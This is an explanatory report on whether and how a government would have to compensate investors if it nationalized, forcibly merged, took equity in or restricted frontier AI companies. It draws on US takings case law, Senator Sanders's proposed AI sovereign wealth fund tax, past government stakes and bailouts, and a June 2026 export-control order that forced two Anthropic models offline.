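# Compensating investors when frontier AI companies are nationalized or forcibly merged

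## What a takeover of an AI company would involve, and who would have to be paid

Nationalization is the transfer of ownership or lasting control of a private company to the state. Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947 and paid the mine owners for them. In a forced merger, the state orders several companies to combine, and their owners receive cash or a share of the combined body. Britain's Railways Act of 1921 merged about 120 railway companies into four, and stockholders in the old companies received stock in the new ones. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI unit, develop the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026, no government has nationalized one or forced it to merge. Several writers on AI policy have described how a government might bring frontier AI development under its control, and any such plan has to address the companies' existing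 owners.

### The power to take and the duty to pay

A government that wants a company can try to buy it from its owners. If they refuse or ask too much, the government can use eminent domain, the state's power to take property for public use without the owner's consent. The power is best known for taking land for roads and pipelines, but it also covers other kinds of property.

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment limits this power: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Just compensation is normally the property's fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to deal. A government with a public purpose and the legal authority to act may therefore take property if it pays. The owner can dispute the amount in court, and can argue that the use is not a public one, but generally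 cannot keep the property by refusing the money.

The rule is fairly easy to apply to a house or a field, because similar ones are sold all the time. It is harder to apply to frontier AI companies, because there are few of them, their prices swing by hundreds of billions of dollars, and much of what investors pay for is a hope about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

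### Why some people want a single project

The case for one supervised project rests mostly on security and safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out the usual reasons without taking a side on whether the US government should start one. In her view in September 2025, private companies were building powerful AI with very little government oversight, whereas the state had been closely involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Companies may also be unable to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work, which can be copied like any file. She cites a report by RAND, a US research organization, which found that keeping the weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,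 urged a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

Cost is another reason to combine AI projects. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that, if trends continued, only the richest companies and states would soon be able to afford to train the largest models. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would bring the biggest training runs together in heavily secured facilities. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one large technology company or one state.

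Some people who think the present arrangement is dangerous do not want a national project either. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) accept that a national project would make safeguards easier to impose and limit the spread of dangerous models, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate the risks of war, of humans losing control of the AI, and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high, and they would prefer an international halt. A halt would also raise the question of whether to compensate investors, since they would own companies that could no longer do what they had funded them to do.

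These writers have not focused on compensating the existing owners. None of the seven safety features in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan concerns buying the companies out. Barnett and Scher ask, as a question for further research, how a national project could bring in other developers, at home or abroad. Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot, add money gradually, and fold in the remaining projects only in its fourth phase, with access to advanced AI chips as a key inducement to take part. That might persuade a company that needs chips, but a finance ministry would still have to work out what to offer the shareholders of a company that already has plenty.

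A government could try to avoid the question of payment by leaving investors their shares. The US Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Investors would still own the companies, though the result might resemble nationalization in practice. She adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Whether investors could demand payment is also much less clear than when the government takes the company outright.

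### The companies and what their owners hold

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on the profits and a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares on a stock exchange, and the company's market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. A privately held company has no daily share price. The closest substitute is the price of new shares in its latest funding round, which the company agrees with a few large investors.

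Investors in private companies often receive preferred shares, which give them a prior claim to money if someone buys the company or it closes. Suppose an investor pays $20 million for preferred shares that make up a tenth of a company, with the right to get the $20 million back first. If the company is then sold for $100 million, a tenth would be only $10 million, so the investor takes the $20 million and the other shareholders divide the remaining $80 million. If it is sold for $500 million, the investor converts to ordinary (common) shares and collects $50 million. The preference matters only when the price is below $200 million. These terms are realistic. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the same right to their money back for investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company goes public, so the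 problem mainly affects companies that are still private.

The leading American developers differ a good deal in legal form, as the table shows.

| Developer | Legal form in December 2026 | Latest headline valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq | About $1.75 trillion (November 19, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, privately held, with a nonprofit foundation above it | $852 billion (March 2026); now seeking $1.25 trillion |
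| xAI | Unit of SpaceX, which is listed on Nasdaq | None of its own; SpaceX about $1.95 trillion (November 19, 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, which is listed | None of its own |
| Meta's AI unit | Unit of Meta, which is listed | None of its own |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors still own their shares as they would in any other company, and a government that took the shares could not use the public purpose to justify paying nothing. However, the company's status may already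 have lowered the share price. Before the listing, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and a government paying the market price would benefit from any such discount.

OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since a reorganization in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of the company and appoints its board, so a charity would be among the claimants in any takeover.

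Anthropic has the most complicated ownership of the group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists five classes of common stock. The public could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote in ordinary matters, and belong mainly to strategic business partners. The other three classes have no claim on profits. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets it choose a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through their own company, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Class E shares go to other employees and carry votes on only a few subjects.

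A government that bought every Class A share on Nasdaq would therefore still not control Anthropic. It would have at most 49.9% of the general vote and could not pick most of the directors. To get control, it would need the Class T and Class F shares, or a law that overrode them. There is no obvious way to price those shares, because a buyer who cared only about future profits would pay nothing for them, while one who wanted to decide what the company builds might pay a great deal.

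xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit each belong to a single parent company. If the US government took Google DeepMind, it would owe the money to Alphabet, and Alphabet's shareholders would benefit only to the extent that their own shares held their value. Having one payee would simplify the paperwork but not the valuation, because no one buys or sells shares in the unit alone, and someone would first have to decide which staff, computers and models belong to it. Alphabet and some other large technology companies would have to be paid both as parent companies and as investors, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold stakes in the independent labs.

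### The sums involved

Anthropic's first day of trading illustrates how unsteady the prices are. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, valuing it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares in total and a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. If a government had taken the company that day, it could have argued for compensation at the offer price, about half a trillion dollars less than its owners would have claimed at the opening price. Six months earlier, investors had valued the company at $965 billion in a private round recorded by Forge Global.

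The offering also covered only about one share in eighteen. A market value applies the price of the shares that trade to all the others, and nobody knows whether the holders of the rest could have sold at $97.

OpenAI's value is harder to determine. It announced in June that it had filed to go public (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026), but it has not yet listed. The $852 billion valuation dates from March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had expected. By December 1, it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the amount to no more than $20 billion, and had still not completed the round (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The $1.25 trillion is therefore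 an asking price, not a fair market value, but the March valuation is nine months old and may be too low.

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, after which investors valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Its shares rose 19% on June 12, their first day of trading, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX surges past $2.5 trillion in Nasdaq debut, closes in on Amazon* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. ABC News gives a value of $2.1 trillion at the end of that day and about $1.95 trillion by November 19. Most of the business is rockets and satellites, and the market value does not show how much of the total comes from xAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer put SpaceX at $800 billion in 2025, $450 billion less than the combined company after the merger, but that difference may not all come from xAI because the rocket business could have gained value over the same months.

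Anthropic at its first closing price and OpenAI at its March valuation are together worth $2.6 trillion, or $3 trillion if OpenAI gets the price it is seeking. For comparison, total federal spending in fiscal year 2025 was about $7 trillion. Belfield estimated that a training run on the scale possible by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so at current prices, buying out the two companies would cost several times as much as building the computing infrastructure for a frontier project.

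An official planning a takeover would first ask whether the law requires payment for the planned step, which may be a transfer of shares, a set of controls or a shutdown. The official would then decide what to take, determine the date and legal standard for pricing it, and value it. The next step would be to divide the award among the claimants and, in a merger, set how many new shares each old one is worth. Foreign investors may have treaty rights. Someone must also decide who sets the final price and whether the owners receive cash, bonds or something else, and the legislature must be willing to pass the result.

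## Deciding whether taking shares requires payment

A government can obtain shares in an AI company by taking them under eminent domain, by imposing an equity tax, which the company pays by issuing shares to the government instead of paying cash, or by pressing the company into a deal. Under eminent domain, the government has to pay market value. Supporters of an equity tax believe the government would owe nothing for the shares, but no court has ruled on this. In a deal, the owners get whatever the company's board negotiates, and a shareholder who thinks the board gave away too much probably can't sue the government over it.

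### Taking the shares outright

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property only for "public use", but the courts read that phrase broadly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, a struggling Connecticut city, wanted to redevelop 90 acres next to a planned Pfizer research facility as a hotel, homes, shops and offices. Nine people who owned 15 properties there refused to sell. The city wanted the properties because of their location, and nobody alleged that they were run-down. The Court let the city take them by five votes to four. It read "public use" to mean public purpose, held that economic development qualifies, and largely deferred to the city's judgment about what it needed. It also declined to require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would arrive.

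A law that nationalized a frontier AI company for national security would very likely pass this test, and Congress would not have to prove that a state project would be safer than a private one. A forced merger could be harder to defend. Under *Kelo*, the government may not take property from one private party just to give it to another, even if it pays, and may not use a public purpose as a pretext. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, added that the Constitution forbids transfers meant to favor particular private parties when the public benefits are only incidental. New London adopted its plan before anyone knew who the private tenants would be, whereas in a merger of AI labs the recipient of the assets would be known from the start. If Congress transferred one lab to a named rival, the losing owners would have a serious argument that the taking was not for public use. That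 argument would be weaker if the state controlled the merged body, or if all the old owners held shares in it.

The most important case for shares, which are personal property rather than land, is the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program authorized by a 1937 law required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop free of charge in certain years. They owed 47 percent in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the year after. A government committee sold the raisins or gave them away, and returned any net proceeds to the growers. The proceeds were less than the cost of growing the crop in one of the two years and zero in the other. The Horne family refused to take part and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

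Eight of the nine justices agreed that this was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that the government must pay when it "takes your car, just as when it takes your home". He also quoted an older decision that the government cannot appropriate a patent without paying, so the rule seems to cover intangible property too. The proportion taken affects how much the government owes, but not whether it owes anything. The Court had already held that New York took property when it made a landlord accept a cable box on her roof. On that reasoning, a government that seized only 5 percent of a lab's shares would still owe compensation.

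The Court also held that the growers' claim on future proceeds did not remove the government's duty to pay them. At most, the claim counted toward the compensation. A government that seized a lab and promised its former owners a share of later profits would therefore have to value that promise and pay the rest of the compensation.

The government's lawyers thought it strange that the Hornes objected to losing raisins but conceded that the government could have banned their sale. Roberts accepted that a ban might cost a grower just as much. But he wrote that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends, and that the government must pay when it acquires property, though not necessarily when it regulates how property is used. Anyone who wants public ownership of AI without compensating investors therefore has a reason to look for a different legal means.

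### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most developed proposal of this kind, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies under common control count as one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the bill would cover.

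A company pays the tax by creating new shares and giving them to the Treasury, until the Treasury holds 50 percent of every class. It may not pay with existing shares, and any limit in its charter on issuing shares does not apply. Suppose a company has 100 shares and gives 100 new ones to the Treasury. The old holders keep all their shares, but their stake falls from 100 percent of the company to 50 percent.

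Companies dilute their shareholders all the time by selling new shares, and the shareholders usually don't mind, because money comes in. Under the bill, none does:

| Event | Old holders' shares | New shares | Value of company | Value of old holders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 (100%) | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Company sells 100 shares at $10 | 100 (50%) | 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
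| Company pays the 50 percent tax | 100 (50%) | 100 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Company underpays, and owes 60 percent | 100 (40%) | 150 | $1,000 | $400 |

The last row is the penalty for underpayment. A company that hands over too few shares must bring the government's holding up to 60 percent.

In economic terms, the tax Sen. Bernie Sanders proposes would recur, though his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes it as one-time. Whenever the company later issues more shares, including shares for its staff, it must issue the same number to the fund. Suppose the company in the example has paid the tax, and new investors then put in $100 at a fair price. The company is now worth $1,100. The fund still owns half, or $550, and the new investors own $100 worth, which leaves $450 for the original holders, who had $500 before. So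 whenever the company raises money, its earlier private investors in effect lose half that amount to the fund. In a round the size of OpenAI's in March, $122 billion, they would lose $61 billion.

The rule that the fund gets half of every class matters a good deal for a company like Anthropic, where special shares carry control. The fund would receive half of the Class T shares, which choose most of the board, and a second Class F share to match the founders' one. Because half is not a majority, the fund could block anything that needed a majority vote but could not pass anything alone. If it disagreed with the Long-Term Benefit Trust about directors, it is not obvious who would win, though the fund would win if it held 60 percent.

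A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allow. These directors could pursue worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals, even against the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders, without being liable for it.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and only that business would pay the tax. Alphabet could presumably do this by giving its own shareholders stock in a new AI company, and the fund would then own half of that company. But the bill also says that an AI company may not be held by any entity engaged in another business, and it doesn't define "held". Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in independent labs within three months, probably at poor prices. The state would receive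 none of those shares, so any claim for that loss would have to challenge a restriction rather than a taking, which is harder to win.

The bill has no fallback if a court finds a taking. It sets aside no compensation and offers no cash tax as a substitute. It also lacks a severability clause, which would usually keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it. Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion, about a year's federal spending. If a court let the transfer stand but ordered payment, the government would have to pay full price for half the industry. Companies might also refuse to issue the shares and argue in their defense that the demand was a taking, as the Hornes did when the government demanded part of their raisin crop.

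### Does calling it a tax change anything?

Before the text of the bill came out, law professor Ilya Somin argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is confiscation, even if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, he argued, the government could take over a house by levying a tax payable in land-use rights. He accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but he thinks this plan is clearly a taking, largely because Sanders openly wants control of the companies.

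The idea for the bill came from two other law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they start from the taxing power, which lets Congress claim property without paying market value for it. That property need not be money, and Americans have long paid some taxes in goods, land and even labor. They also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing shares, without confiscating them.

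Their best precedent is the Supreme Court's *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), which they rely on again in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and young oysters grow on old shells, so the state required oyster packers to hand over 10 percent of their empty shells, or the cash equivalent if the state preferred, as a condition of their license. One firm offered the $25 license fee but refused to give up the shells, arguing that the state was taking them without compensation. The Court ruled that because Maryland could lawfully have charged a tax equal to a tenth of the shells' value, it could collect the shells instead, since the result for the packer was "not materially different".

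In *Horne*, the government relied on this 1929 case and lost. Roberts distinguished it by saying that wild oysters belonged to the state of Maryland, so the packers were paying for something that was never theirs, whereas raisins are the product of the growers' own labor. The 1929 opinion instead rests on the power to tax, and it mentions that some of the oysters came from Virginia and New Jersey. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Horne Case and the Public Trust in Wildlife* raised the same objection before the *Horne* ruling, when the growers' lawyer was arguing that the oysters had been public property. But the Supreme Court has now adopted the narrower reading, which weakens the case for an equity tax.

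The opening findings of Sanders's bill might offer a way around it. They describe AI as a "public resource" that draws its value from humanity's collective intelligence, which would make AI companies look more like oyster packers than raisin growers. This argument seems weak because Maryland owned its oysters by law before anyone packed them, while the federal government never owned the books and computer code used to train AI models. Somin adds that nearly everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, and that authors whose work a company used illegally can sue it for damages.

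Supporters of the bill can also point out that it applies to a whole industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the legal scholar Ari Glogower's summary of the case law, in which a typical tax falls on a broad group with something in common and a typical taking falls on one owner. The bill resembles a tax in this respect because it covers every company over the threshold. It also resembles a tax on another of Glogower's tests, whether the money goes to the general welfare, because the fund would make payments to the whole public. But general application isn't enough to make the bill a tax, since the raisin program applied to raisin growers in general and was still a taking.

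The use of new shares is a better argument for the government, though it probably cannot win the case alone. The growers in *Horne* lost particular raisins that they had grown. Under the bill, no shareholder loses a share, and it is hard to describe a share that does not exist yet as somebody's property. But the company has to create shares it could have sold and give them away. If that were always lawful, Congress could order a company to issue the government 9,900 new shares for every 100 old ones, and the government would own 99 percent of the company without paying anything. It is hard to imagine the justices who decided *Horne* accepting this.

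The remaining issue is control. A tax normally exists to raise money, and this one might not raise much for years. The fund may not make payouts that require it to sell shares, and AI companies do not typically pay dividends, as the tax scholar Avi-Yonah notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). Sanders conceded that many of the companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. For some time, then, votes could be the main thing the government gets. Still, Congress often uses taxes to change behavior. Maryland also wanted the shells for the oyster beds rather than for their cash value, and the Court called that purpose highly beneficent.

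Control matters more because it makes shares less like cash. The 1929 ruling depended on shells being "ordinary articles of commerce", so that a packer had no reason to care whether he gave up shells or their price. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves call this the biggest hurdle. On one reading of the case law, a general liability payable in interchangeable assets is a tax, while a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. They suggest that shares traded on a stock exchange are close enough to cash, though no court has said so. That is plausible for a small number of Anthropic's Class A shares, but much less so for the Class T and Class F shares, which nobody trades, for OpenAI's unlisted shares, or for half the votes in any company. Maryland's law also set a cash equivalent, which the bill does not.

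Relying on the oyster case raises another difficulty. If payment in kind is lawful because the government could have demanded the same amount in cash, the argument works only if Congress could levy a cash tax of half a company's value. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this objection and reply that the reach of the rule is uncertain. They also say, however, that although the law might class their tax as an excise, people would probably view it as a property tax in economic effect. The rule might well cover a general tax on property.

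Somin seems to have the stronger argument about this bill, though not about every equity tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz originally proposed a one-time tax that left the government without a controlling interest. A tax of a few percent, payable in ordinary listed shares or in cash at the company's choice, would look a lot like Maryland's. Sanders's version takes half of all shares, including those that exist only to confer control, and half of any the company issues later.

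### Shares given up in a deal

The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate. In August 2025 it turned federal grants for Intel's chip factories into a stake of about a tenth of the company. Avi-Yonah collects the criticism that followed and finds some of it exaggerated. Two former officials who had run the grant program asked whether policymakers would now set chip strategy as national stewards or as shareholders. Steven Rattner, who ran the Obama administration's takeover of General Motors, wrote that the president's dealings with business could reasonably be called extortion. Part of what Intel got for its shares was money the government had already awarded it.

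Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) report in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that by June 2026 the administration had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority from Congress. They doubt that a similar deal with an AI company could really be voluntary, because the government also decides on the company's federal contracts, antitrust cases and data center rules. After Sanders announced his bill, Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary way for the public to own AI shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz dislike that plan too, because the public might never learn what the companies got in return. Somin thinks such deals are open to legal challenge but "less obviously unconstitutional" than Sanders's plan.

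The rescue of the insurer AIG is the best guide to what happens when somebody does sue. In September 2008, when AIG was on the brink of bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion. As a condition of the loan, the government received 79.9 percent of the equity, equivalent to about four new shares for each old one, in the form of preferred shares that it could convert into common stock. Mintz's *Federal Circuit Rules that Starr International Lacks Standing to Pursue Class Claims* (2017) explains that AIG then merged every 20 existing common shares into one, which gave it enough room under its charter to issue the new common shares. Sanders's bill would avoid that step by overriding charters.

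Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued on behalf of itself and other shareholders. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had acted illegally, because the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to AIG but not take the company's equity in exchange. Lawyers call it an illegal exaction when the government obtains property that it had no legal authority to demand. Yet the judge awarded no damages. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt, and in his view the shareholders had lost nothing, because the fifth of the company they kept was worth more than the whole company would have been in bankruptcy.

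The shareholders then lost the ruling as well. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the appeals court held that the claims over the equity belonged exclusively to AIG because AIG had issued the new shares. The court did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully. Insurance Journal's *Court Denies Shareholder Claim Against AIG Bailout Case Led by Starr's Greenberg* (2017) reported that AIG had the right to sue and chose not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, so the ruling stands.

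This means that if an AI company "agrees" to give up shares, its board's decision is likely to be final. If Anthropic's directors issued a tenth of the company to the Treasury for nothing, its public shareholders would be poorer, but on the reasoning in *Starr* the claim against the government would belong to Anthropic, and the directors who had signed the deal would decide whether to bring it. The ruling also matters for an equity tax, which also works by issuing new shares. A company that wanted to challenge Sanders's tax would be better off suing before the fund's representatives joined its board.

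A board that did sue would face the objection that it had consented, and whether that objection succeeded might depend on what the government had threatened to withhold. The raisin program's defenders said that growers had accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins. In *Horne*, the Court replied that selling one's own produce is not a government benefit, and that the government cannot make people give up property in return for permission to do it. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which it had treated requiring a chemical company to disclose trade secrets for a pesticide permit as a fair exchange.

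AI companies could fall on either side of that line. A lab that gave up shares to win a federal contract or a subsidy would have received a benefit the government did not owe it, and would struggle to argue that the deal was a taking. It would have a better case if officials had ordered it to withdraw a model and then demanded shares for letting it back on the market. The government forced Anthropic to pull its Fable model in June 2026, though it did not ask for shares. But a judge may treat permission to sell a dangerous model as a government benefit, like permission to sell pesticides, rather than as an ordinary right, like selling raisins.

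A healthy lab would avoid the problem that left AIG's shareholders with nothing in 2015, because it could use a share price or recent funding round from before the deal to show what the shares were worth. But its directors would still have to be willing to sue a government that regulates the company and now owns part of it.

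## Deciding whether control, restrictions or a shutdown require payment

A government could decide which models a lab trains, who may use them and where its chips go without taking any shares. Whether it owes the investors anything depends mostly on the kind of order it gives. It normally has to pay if officials take over the business and run it, but usually not if they only forbid the company to do certain things, even when the loss is large. A restriction can still require payment if it burdens property so heavily that courts treat it as a taking even though the owner keeps title, but owners seldom win these "regulatory taking" cases.

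### When officials run the company

In May 1943, the US government took possession of most of the country's coal mines to prevent a nationwide strike. Mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, a US flag flew at every mine, and placards read "United States Property!" The government ran the Pewee Coal Company's mine for about five months. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking, although the company had never lost title.

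The justices disagreed about the money. The mine had lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court had awarded Pewee only $2,241.26, the part it traced to the government's own decisions, mainly a wage increase. The Supreme Court upheld that award by five votes to four. Four justices thought that a government running a business should bear its losses, as any proprietor would. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should bear only the losses its own actions had added. The difference could be very large for an AI lab. If officials ran one for a year in which it spent $20 billion more than it earned, the government would bear the whole $20 billion under the first view and might bear none of it under Reed's.

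Officials who directed Anthropic's staff and chose which models ran on its computers would be in much the same position as the officials who ran the coal mines, even if Congress called the arrangement temporary supervision. A licence requirement or a ban on large training runs is different, because the company's managers stay in charge. Requiring the company to admit safety inspectors probably doesn't change that. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land, but it said governments can generally make reasonable inspections a condition of a permit.

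A government can get lasting control of a company without buying its shares, as the United States did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2008, as both were nearing insolvency, their regulator put them into conservatorship, in which an official takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return it received a new class of preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock for almost nothing. The old shareholders kept their shares but lost their dividends and their say in the business. In August 2012, just as the companies were becoming profitable again, the regulator and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all future profits would go to the Treasury. The shareholders calculated that this cost the companies more than $100 billion.

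Their takings claims failed for much the same reason as the AIG shareholders' claims. In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the federal appeals court that had decided the AIG case held that the claims belonged to the companies. The 2008 law on conservatorship had also transferred the shareholders' right to sue on the companies' behalf to the conservator, which was unlikely to sue over its own decision.

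The shareholders did better with a claim for breach of contract. In August 2023, a jury in Washington found that the 2012 change broke an implied promise of good faith in the terms of the shares, and awarded about $612 million to the preferred shareholders of both companies and the common shareholders of Freddie Mac. In March 2025, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. The award is less than 1 percent of what the shareholders said the change had cost the companies, partly because their lawyers measured the damage by the fall in share prices when the government announced the change.

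Congress could pass a similar law for AI companies, but that law would probably be harder to defend in court. Courts have rejected takings claims from the owners of failed banks partly because anyone who buys into a bank knows that regulators may seize it. No such law existed when today's investors bought into OpenAI or Anthropic. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also needed the Treasury's money to survive, which made the first set of terms easier to defend. But a lab that can raise billions from private investors doesn't need a rescue.

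### When the owners stay in charge

A rule that leaves owners in charge can still be a taking if it makes the property worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the lots had lost all their value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that ends all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do.

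The wipeout rule from *Lucas* may protect only land, and AI companies own little of it. Justice Scalia warned in that case that owners of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, since states have long controlled commerce closely. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a case in which two appeals judges struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One judge thought the law wiped out a property right. The other thought the wipeout rule should cover only land but found that the law failed a looser test.

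Even if the rule covers software, few AI companies could show a total loss. A lab refused a licence for its newest model could argue that the model had become worthless, but the government would reply that the lab still had other models to sell, and courts usually look at the property as a whole. A ban on large training runs would likewise leave a lab free to sell the models it had already trained. The best claim would belong to a start-up that had raised billions of dollars to train its first large model and had nothing else to sell.

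Most companies would therefore have to rely on the looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, in part because the owner could keep using the station as it always had and earn a reasonable return. Courts applying the test consider how much value the rule destroys, how far it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and whether the government's action has the character of a classic taking, a factor whose meaning Musser calls "often mysterious".

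An ordinary licence requirement would almost certainly not require compensation. It costs money and causes delay, but many industries need licences, and the company can go on trading once it has one. A ban on large training runs is a harder case, because it could destroy most of the value of a company whose share price rests on hopes of AGI. But courts have denied owners compensation for losses of that size. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in a district where a man owned a brickyard. He said his land had fallen in value from $800,000 to about $60,000, and the Supreme Court still let the city enforce the ban without paying him.

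The investors' expectations would also be a problem for their claims. In June 2026, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Government lawyers would make the same argument. It would work better against someone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, after the government had forced two of the company's models off the market, than against someone who invested years earlier, when few people expected Washington to limit what a lab could train.

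### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic received that order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

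The order was formally a licence requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed permission before exporting the models or letting foreign nationals use them anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used that power to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. It lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Fable was available again worldwide. DW reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among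 other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The government thus gained some influence over how the company operates without paying for it.

Nobody appears to have claimed compensation. Anthropic complied with the order, but called it a misunderstanding and sent staff to Washington to argue against it. The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the government's powers under export-control and emergency-powers law. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm.

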